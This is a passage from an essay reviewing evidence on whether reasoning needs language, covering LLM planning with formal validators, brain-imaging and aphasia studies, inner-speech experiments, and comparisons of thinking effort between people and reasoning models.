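| 10 tasks with a real robot dog | 50 | 70 | 100 |

On the 134 tasks, the planner chose about four fifths of the actions. The harder tasks included requests such as cooking an egg, when the agent had no "cook" action. On these, the planner almost never found a complete solution, and the language model chose most of the actions. The precondition checks still helped a great deal. With only 16 tasks, though, the difference between the last two columns is one task for GPT-4o-mini and three for GPT-4o.

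On the robot dog, neither the planner nor the language model was enough alone. The planner by itself completed three of the ten tasks. It failed one in which the robot had to ask a person about a missing bag, and the person would hand it over only in exchange for a drink. No engineer could have put every such reply into a domain file. The language model by itself handled that task but failed at simply picking up a bag.

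### Planning and checking without a solver

These results suggest using sentences for whatever nobody could specify in advance, and formal code for the rules that must always hold. One objection is that most of the gains come from older models. If Gemini 3.1 Pro can solve more problems than a leading planner, the planner may soon be unnecessary.

Models can also do some of the checking. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, had a model write a plan, then check each action's preconditions in turn and write down the resulting state. If the model found a mistake, it tried again with its failed attempts in its context. This raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on the PlanBench block problems from 49.8% to 89.3%. On a similar set, a majority vote over five checks worked almost as well as feedback from an exact validator. Earlier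 attempts at self-checking had often failed because the models approved bad plans. The improvement seems to come from making the model follow a validator's procedure in writing.

But in both studies, the models received the problem in PDDL. The results show that a strong model can often plan without the external solver, but they leave open whether it could plan without the formal description. The model needs exact preconditions to check its plan against, which an English request such as "tidy the kitchen" doesn't contain.

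Planners still have some advantages. The planner in Corrêa and colleagues' test solved 31 of 45 problems about planetary rovers, compared with 16 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, although it did much worse on problems about making sandwiches (23 against 44). Planners usually needed only seconds on one processor core, while DeepSeek-R1 needs over 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory to run. Some planners guarantee the shortest plan, which no language model does.

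The strongest remaining case for formal code is that a validator can check plans written in it. The validator doesn't have to search for a plan, and it applies the same rules to every plan it checks. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) combined o1 models with an external verifier, which improved their performance and guaranteed that any plan the combined system returned was correct. A better model would need fewer attempts to produce a plan that passes, but its confidence in a plan would not guarantee that the plan was correct.

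A validator can confirm that a plan obeys the rules in the domain file, but not that those rules describe the real kitchen or that the goal is what the user meant. La Malfa and colleagues' system translates the finished plan back into English, which gives the user a chance to notice if it solves the wrong problem.

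## Human evidence and the argument from language-trained models

In the tug-of-war example of Wong and colleagues, English supplies the facts and a program works out what follows from them. Some neuroscientists think the human brain divides the work similarly. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, argue that adults can think without using language at all. By language they mean words and the grammar that combines them, so picturing a route or writing the digit 9 doesn't count as using language. They also distinguish between needing language to think and merely thinking faster with it, and between needing it as a child to learn a skill and needing it as an adult to use that skill.

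### Language areas during reasoning

The brain's language network is a group of areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, on the left side in most people. It is active when people understand or produce language, whether spoken, written or signed. Researchers find it with functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity. Its exact location varies slightly from person to person, so each volunteer first reads sentences and strings of made-up words in the scanner. The areas that respond more to the sentences are that person's language network.

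The volunteers then do other tasks in the scanner. According to Fedorenko and colleagues, the language network shows little activity while people do arithmetic, read computer code, hold information in working memory or work out what somebody else believes. Other areas become active instead, many of them in the multiple demand network, which responds to difficult tasks of many kinds.

Formal logic had received less attention, although philosophers have often tied it to language. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, conclude that the language of thought isn't a natural language such as English. They scanned 29 adults and gave them some or all of three tasks:

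- In the number task, people saw one list turn into another, such as 5, 7 into 7, 5, 7, and had to find the rule. For comparison, they also applied rules that the experimenters had shown them.
- In the syllogism task, they judged whether a conclusion followed. Suppose that if the block is large, it is not yellow. It is easy to see that a large block isn't yellow, and harder to see that a yellow block isn't large.
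- In the pattern task, they picked the odd one out of four images. The easier version required little reasoning.

The table shows how much more the language network responded to the first condition in each row than to the second:

| Comparison | People | Extra response, % signal change |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences and made-up words | 29 | 1.55 |
| Finding a rule and applying one | 17 | 0.26 |
| Harder and easier syllogisms | 23 | −0.04 |
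| Harder and easier patterns | 17 | 0.15 |

Only one of the three logic results, the one for finding rules, was statistically significant, and it was small. The multiple demand network responded strongly to finding rules and to the harder patterns. The harder syllogisms engaged a different set of frontal and parietal areas rather than either network.

The language network responded strongly to every syllogism because people had to read it. The response didn't grow when the deduction became harder, even in syllogisms with made-up words ("If the tep is ag"). The extra logical work evidently happened elsewhere, but the comparison can't rule out that the language network contributed to the easier deductions. Functional MRI is also slow, and Kean and colleagues accept that it could miss a brief use of language.

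### Reasoning with severe aphasia

Brain scans can show that an area is active during a task, but not that the task requires it. Researchers therefore also study people with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. Kean and colleagues tested two men, S.A. and G.S., who had extensive damage to the language areas. Both scored at or near chance on several tests of grammar and had great difficulty working out who splashed whom in "The diver splashed the dolphin".

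On a paper version of the number task, S.A. found 19 of 25 rules and G.S. found 39 of 40. Neither differed significantly from a group of 40 healthy people of similar age. On a pattern test from a standard intelligence scale, they scored 25 and 26 out of 30, about two standard deviations above the average for their ages. G.S. could also diagram a rule he had found, such as reversing the list.

Two patients is a small number, but such severe impairment is rare, and people with milder aphasia might be reasoning with whatever language they have left. If even one person reasons normally without grammar, grammar isn't necessary for that kind of reasoning in an adult. Fedorenko and colleagues cite other people with severe aphasia who could do mathematics, make plans, follow nonverbal instructions and reason about causes. Conversely, people with Williams syndrome can have nearly typical language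 despite an intellectual disability, and some people with brain damage speak well but struggle to solve problems.

The logic study's conclusion about the language of thought goes somewhat further than its data. Fodor's language of thought is a formal language, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares to a computer's machine language. The experiments suggest that adults don't use English for formal logic, but this doesn't mean they use a formal code. Kean and colleagues acknowledge that mental pictures or remembered templates would also fit the results, although they think probabilistic programs like those of Wong and colleagues may be the most promising idea. The two men also took no purely deductive test, since syllogisms are given in words and the pattern test requires both guessing and deduction.

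Kean and colleagues suggest that English may be a poor code for logic because its sentences are often vague or ambiguous. They cite language models that reasoned much better when they translated sentences into logic for an external solver. That evidence is weaker now that Gemini 3.1 Pro solves about as many planning problems as a leading planner.

### Patients whose reasoning suffers

Other researchers find that aphasia is associated with poor reasoning. Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia*, analysed the records of 60 people with left-hemisphere strokes, 37 of whom had aphasia. In separate tests, the patients had to arrange pictures to tell a story, point out what was missing from a drawing, and match photographs of faces. A separate sample of 81 patients, 46 of them with aphasia, had to sort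 cards by a hidden rule, such as colour or shape. The examiner said only "correct" or "incorrect", and changed the rule without warning.

| Test | With aphasia | Without aphasia |
|---|---|---|
| Story order | 34.8% | 60.8% |
| Missing part | 49.0% | 68.5% |
| Matching faces | 81% | 84% |
| Hidden rules found in card sorting | 2.6 of 6 | 4.4 of 6 |

Baldo and colleagues adjusted the first three comparisons for age, education, time since the stroke and the size of the injury. Only the difference in story order remained significant, and they conclude that aphasia is associated with a specific weakness in reasoning. But one significant result and one non-significant result don't show that the two gaps differ, and the unadjusted gaps were 26 points for story order and nearly 20 for the missing part. By published norms for healthy people, more of the patients with aphasia were clearly impaired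 at finding the missing part (18.9%) than at ordering the story (13.5%), the opposite of what we would expect if they had a specific reasoning problem.

Card sorting provides better evidence. Patients who had more trouble understanding speech tended to find fewer rules (the correlation between comprehension and rules found was 0.46). The seven patients with the most severe comprehension problems each found at most one rule.

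### Why the aphasia findings conflict

Differences in injury size are one likely reason. In the sample of 60, the average injury was 136 cubic centimetres in people with aphasia and 32 in the others. A stroke damages whatever tissue loses its blood supply, so one that destroys language areas often destroys part of a neighbouring system too. Adjusting for injury volume doesn't correct for location. Kean and colleagues therefore give more weight to a patient who has lost language and kept logic than to a correlation across many patients. Baldo and colleagues also accept that separate but overlapping networks could produce their results.

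They have a good reply, however, which is that reasoning can survive the loss of grammar but suffers when words lose their meaning. Most of the famous cases of preserved reasoning involve people who have lost grammar but understand many single words, and who may still be able to talk to themselves in fragments. Many patients of this kind also did well in the samples of Baldo and colleagues. The worst results came from people with conditions such as Wernicke's aphasia, who often speak fluently but make little sense, and who have trouble understanding even simple words. The evidence from S.A. and G.S. doesn't fully answer this reply, because it mainly concerns their failure with grammar. But nobody had shown that the patients who did worst reasoned badly because their inner speech was disordered. Damage to the knowledge behind the words could affect both speech and reasoning.

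The tasks also differ. Sorting cards by a changing rule requires a person to remember the current rule, notice when it no longer works and stop using it, and someone good at logic could be bad at this. Task differences don't as easily explain the conflicting results on pattern problems. An earlier study by Baldo and colleagues found that people with aphasia were especially bad at pattern problems that required combining relations, but S.A. and G.S. excelled at a similar test.

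Another possibility is that people need language to learn to reason but not to reason afterward. Baldo and colleagues describe a woman they call Chelsea, who was born with severe hearing loss and had no access to language until she received hearing aids at 32. She then learned many words but very little grammar. She scored average or better on jigsaws and block patterns but did badly at putting the events of a story in order. On the Raven's matrices test, she solved all the problems that only required completing a visual pattern, but just 20% of those that required reasoning about relations.

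Chelsea and G.S. both had very little grammar, but G.S. had grown up with language. Perhaps language helped him develop abilities that no longer depended on it, just as captions helped train image classifiers that later worked without them. One case is weak evidence for this, particularly because Chelsea also had no formal education. Her parents, who had six and nine years of schooling, scored in the normal range. Fedorenko and colleagues point to other deaf people who grew up with little language and still learned mathematics and reasoned about relations and causes, although some of their skills developed late.

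Reasoning about other people's beliefs fits the distinction between learning and use better. In *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025) note that deaf children who have no conventional sign language struggle with it, while adults with aphasia show no pronounced difficulty. They suggest that children learn what others think largely because others tell them. But the deaf children may struggle because they miss thousands of conversations about what people want and believe, rather than because they lack a code for representing those wants and beliefs.

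### Blocking inner speech

Experiments on healthy adults avoid the problem of brain damage that extends beyond the language areas. *Inner Speech* (Alderson-Day and Fernyhough, 2015) describes a common way to block inner speech, called articulatory suppression. People repeat simple words, such as the days of the week, while they do the main task. For comparison, the same people or another group tap out a pattern instead. If repeating words impairs performance more than tapping does, inner speech probably contributed to the task.

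Verbal interference can make healthy people resemble patients. *The influence of articulatory suppression on the control of implicit sequence knowledge* describes a card-sorting study by Dunbar and Sussman. When the rule first changed, people who were repeating words made more errors by sticking with the old rule, but people who were listening for tones did not. Lupyan (2009) found that verbal interference made it harder to group things by a perceptual property, such as the colour shared by cherries and bricks, but did not affect grouping by theme. A visual and spatial side task did not produce the same pattern.

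The results of verbal interference studies depend on whether the comparison task is equally difficult. Newton and de Villiers found that verbal interference, but not nonverbal interference, disrupted reasoning about false beliefs. *What the online manipulation of linguistic activity can tell us about language and thought* recounts that Dungan and Saxe then matched the two interference tasks more closely in difficulty and found them similarly disruptive. Articulatory suppression also has no standard version, and a 2026 review, *Variability and methodological choices in articulatory suppression tasks*, found a wide variety in use.

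Kean and colleagues add that repeating syllables mainly occupies areas for producing and hearing speech, rather than the network that handles words and grammar. If so, impaired performance while repeating syllables may show only that people were silently repeating a rule to keep it in mind. This plausibly explains the card-sorting results, where people seem to lose track of the rule. It supports the view that people use language to hold a rule in short-term memory, but not that they use it to work out the rule.

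In an experiment by Hermer-Vazquez, Spelke and Katsnelson, disoriented people failed to combine wall colour with room shape while repeating speech. Spelke took this as a sign that natural language lets people combine kinds of information that other animals keep apart. In 2008, Ratliff and Newcombe reported that the effect appeared only when people had not been told explicitly what they would have to do. They also found that a spatial side task was at least as disruptive as repeating speech, and that in a larger room neither task caused the problem.

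Baldo and colleagues describe a further test in which five people with aphasia did a version of the task. The researchers who ran it concluded that language probably helps people but isn't critical. Language may help people notice or remember the coloured wall, especially when they don't know it will matter. But if people can use the wall while repeating speech in a larger room, they don't need to form a silent sentence to combine the two kinds of information.

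### People who report little inner speech

*Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice* (Nedergaard and Lupyan, 2024) compared 46 adults who reported hardly any inner speech with 47 who reported a great deal. The first group did worse at remembering words and at judging whether the names of two pictured objects, such as a sock and a clock, rhymed. The groups did not differ in how well they switched between tasks or in how much categories affected their perception.

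The difference in rhyming is hardly surprising, because rhymes depend on the sounds of words. The lack of a difference in task switching is more informative, because earlier studies had linked task switching to silent verbal reminders. Nedergaard told the University of Copenhagen that some participants tapped with the index finger for one kind of task and the middle finger for another, so a finger can evidently mark the current rule as well as a word can. According to BBC Science Focus, people with little inner speech did as well as the other group on memory and rhyme when they said the words aloud.

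These people had normal access to language and could have used it without hearing an inner voice. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough describe a condensed form of inner speech, based on Vygotsky's account, that keeps little of the sound or grammar of ordinary speech. They also note that questionnaire results about inner speech can differ from reports collected at random moments of the day. The study therefore shows that people can manage several tasks without experiencing inner speech, but not that they can manage them without words.

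Habits of thought also vary between cultures. Baldo and colleagues cite a study in which inner speech helped European Americans with nonverbal reasoning but could disrupt East Asian Americans' reasoning on particular tasks. Thinking in words may be partly a learned strategy.

### The argument from what AI systems can do

Rothschild (2025), in *Language and Thought*, treats the development of AI as an enormous experiment on what language adds to a mind. Rothschild observes that language models reason across many domains, including physical objects, numbers, places and people's goals, and can combine them in one inference. If someone asks GPT-4 what will happen to an unopened roll of toilet paper on a table with one short leg, it answers sensibly that the roll will move towards the low side and may fall off. Rothschild claims that no system trained without language has comparable breadth. Game-playing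 networks play their own games extremely well, but need far more practice than a person to learn a new one.

Mastery of grammar alone wouldn't explain this. Rothschild imagines a fluent fool that, when asked why American states have different birds as mascots, replies that birds build nests in many states. Its sentences are grammatical and roughly on topic, but it can't answer questions. Language models do much better, so they must have learned more than how to form grammatical sentences.

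Rothschild's explanation is that language compresses the world enough to make general inference practical. "Your bicycle has been stolen" takes about 200 bits to store as text, while a 15-second video of the theft, at the quality of a low-resolution video call, takes about 12 million. The video also shows the thief's jacket, the light on the wall and the moving leaves, nearly all of which is irrelevant to whether the owner will have to walk home. Predicting the next word lets a system ignore such details, which it would have to deal with to predict the next frame. Chess notation is even more compact than language but less general, since it can describe only chess.

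Compactness is also a main reason to think that language evolved to suit communication. Fedorenko and colleagues point out that common words tend to be short and that related words tend to be close together, which makes sentences easier to produce and understand. They take ambiguity as further evidence. Languages can reuse short words because a listener can usually work out from the situation which meaning of "water" the speaker intends, whereas people's own thoughts don't seem ambiguous to them.

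The psychologist Steven Pinker argued that thought doesn't need such economy, because the brain's internal connections can carry large amounts of information quickly. Rothschild replies that inference gets harder as a system has more possibilities to consider, however fast its connections are, so transmission isn't the main constraint. This shows that a compact code would be useful for thinking, but not that the brain uses spoken language as that code.

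### Inherited abstractions

Compression is only part of the explanation, because a useful code also has to keep the right distinctions. A program can shrink a video file to a fraction of its size, but the resulting bits are very hard to reason about. Lupyan and colleagues explain that very many people build a vocabulary over many generations, and its words mark distinctions that others have already found worth making. Most children easily learn number words, which few people could invent. Adults who don't have number words struggle to represent exact quantities, even in a society where everyone else counts.

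This explains the success of language models rather well. A network trained on images has to learn on its own that some things are worth grouping together. Text already groups things under words such as "seven", "promise" and "friction". Each word appears in thousands of contexts, and a network predicts the text better if it learns what those contexts have in common. Goyal and Bengio hoped that sentences would likewise push an agent's internal variables toward the concepts that words name.

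Lupyan and colleagues report direct experimental evidence that people learn named categories more easily than unnamed ones, even when their nonverbal experience is the same. But a name might matter only as a label. Fedorenko and colleagues point out that people can compress nine objects into the symbol 9 as well as into the word "nine", and that mathematical reasoning doesn't engage the language network. Once someone has learned the abstraction, a nonverbal symbol may work just as well.

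The brain scans don't rule out the kind of influence that Lupyan and colleagues describe. Vision has its own brain areas, yet hearing a word can make a person see a picture that would otherwise be invisible to them. Lupyan and colleagues say that such effects "do not imply that the medium of thinking or perceiving is linguistic". The two sides therefore disagree less about the medium than about how far language shapes the concepts people use when they aren't speaking. Rothschild, too, accepts that people may not need language for any form of thought tested so far, and argues only that language makes some inferences much easier.

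### Training on language and thinking in it

Rothschild describes the success of language models as evidence for natural language "as a medium of thought". Their success more directly supports the claim that language is excellent training material. A model trained on text computes in vectors between one word and the next, and some models can carry out several steps of reasoning in vectors alone. The compactness of English may have helped these models learn even if their later computation is not compact in the same way.

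Li, Puig and colleagues came close to separating the two in *Pre-Trained Language Models for Interactive Decision-Making* (2022). They started from GPT-2, which had learned from ordinary text, and trained it further to choose actions in a simulated household. The model received goals, observations and earlier actions as sequences of tokens, written in readable English in some versions and as arbitrary strings that stood for the same things in others. Starting from the language model's weights helped the agent generalise to new tasks, but it made little difference whether the input was English or arbitrary strings. The network's language training was evidently useful even when the input contained no meaningful words.

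The network probably needed the further training to learn what the strings stood for. Without such training, older language models failed badly at block problems when the actions had strange names. The experiment weakens the claim that an agent has to think in English to benefit from training on text, but it doesn't weaken Rothschild's claim about training, since GPT-2 had learned from text.

Interpretability research, which studies the computation inside trained networks, supports the same conclusion. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They found internal features for smallness and for opposites that were active in all three languages, along with others that determined the language of the answer. When they replaced the feature for opposites with one for synonyms,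 the model gave a synonym instead, in whichever language they had asked. So the model used shared features to find the answer, rather than a separate lookup for each language.

Such features are not entirely independent of language. The same researchers found signs that the model defaults to English for output, and reasoning models often do better in one script than another. The features also came from training on human texts, so they may well be the inherited abstractions that Lupyan and colleagues describe, no longer tied to any one language.

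It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from compactness. Text contains explanations, arguments, instructions and answers to questions, while most video contains none of these unless someone is talking. A film of a cook adding salt to water doesn't show why, but a recipe may include the reason. A language model therefore learns from many examples of people reasoning, and might do well because of what the texts contain rather than how briefly they put it. Rothschild partly accepts this, noting that language models benefit from large amounts of information in language as well as from learning the language itself.

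The best test would compare networks trained on language with networks trained only on other data, using nonverbal versions of the same tasks. Lupyan and colleagues propose this test and predict that the networks trained without language could match the intelligence of animals but would do poorly at analogies and at reasoning about other minds. A fair comparison would be hard to make, because the two kinds of data differ in content as well as form.

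Rothschild describes what would refute the claim about AI. One counterexample would be a system with no training on language that could continue videos in ways that showed a good understanding of causes, people and numbers. Another would be a game player that learned new games as quickly as people do. V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025, is a partial step towards the first. After training on more than a million hours of video without text, and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan a robot arm's movements to pick up and place objects in laboratories it had never seen, with a picture as the goal. This is prediction about the physical world without words, but it doesn't involve people's beliefs or arithmetic. Google's video generator Veo 3, also from 2025, can solve some mazes and visual puzzles by generating a video of the solution, but it follows written prompts, so it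 isn't a system without language.

The claim that only language-trained systems reason broadly is therefore based on a short period of engineering, and new video models could overturn it. As Rothschild acknowledges, animals and infants do some reasoning about objects, causes and other agents without words. It is still unknown how far such reasoning can go and how much data and computation it would need.

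### Thinking time in people and models

If a model's written reasoning resembled human thought, the model should write more on problems that take people longer. De Varda and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in DeepSeek-R1 on seven kinds of reasoning task, both within each kind and between kinds.

Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, tested this alignment on guesses about everyday events. In one item, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they had to make it seem like part of the act". People had to choose the better explanation: Alec had jumped up in front of everyone, or his phone had rung during a performance. The correct answer was the phone. Such items have no logical form that reveals how hard they are, so a model can't simply have learned to write more about forms that look difficult. The experiment used 160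 items and 120 people, each of whom answered 40.

Longer items take longer to read, so Arthur removed the effect of length before comparing people's response times with the number of reasoning tokens. The correlations were 0.55 for GPT-OSS-120B, 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.23 for Qwen3-32B. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that the two measures have in common, about 30% for GPT-OSS-120B and 11% for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek V3, which had no special reasoning training and wrote out its steps because it was prompted to, reached 0.20. The difference between V3 and R1 could be chance, so the experiment doesn't show that reasoning training produces the similarity. Averaging many runs of the same model gave a steadier measure of its effort and raised the correlation for the smaller GPT-OSS-20B from 0.41 to 0.55.

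The same items were also hard for both people and models. People were right 82.5% of the time on the items that R1 answered correctly, and 47.8% of the time on those it got wrong, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

None of this shows that people and models think in the same medium. A longer bill takes longer to add up whether someone uses paper or an abacus. Similarly, an item with two nearly equal explanations may require more comparison from any system, whatever code it uses. Arthur makes no claim about shared mechanisms, and suspects that the reasoning itself is nonlinguistic in reasoning models, as the brain scans suggest it is in people. The number of tokens measures how long a model worked. Some models also benefit from rows of dots, so a token can mark extra computation without expressing any of it.
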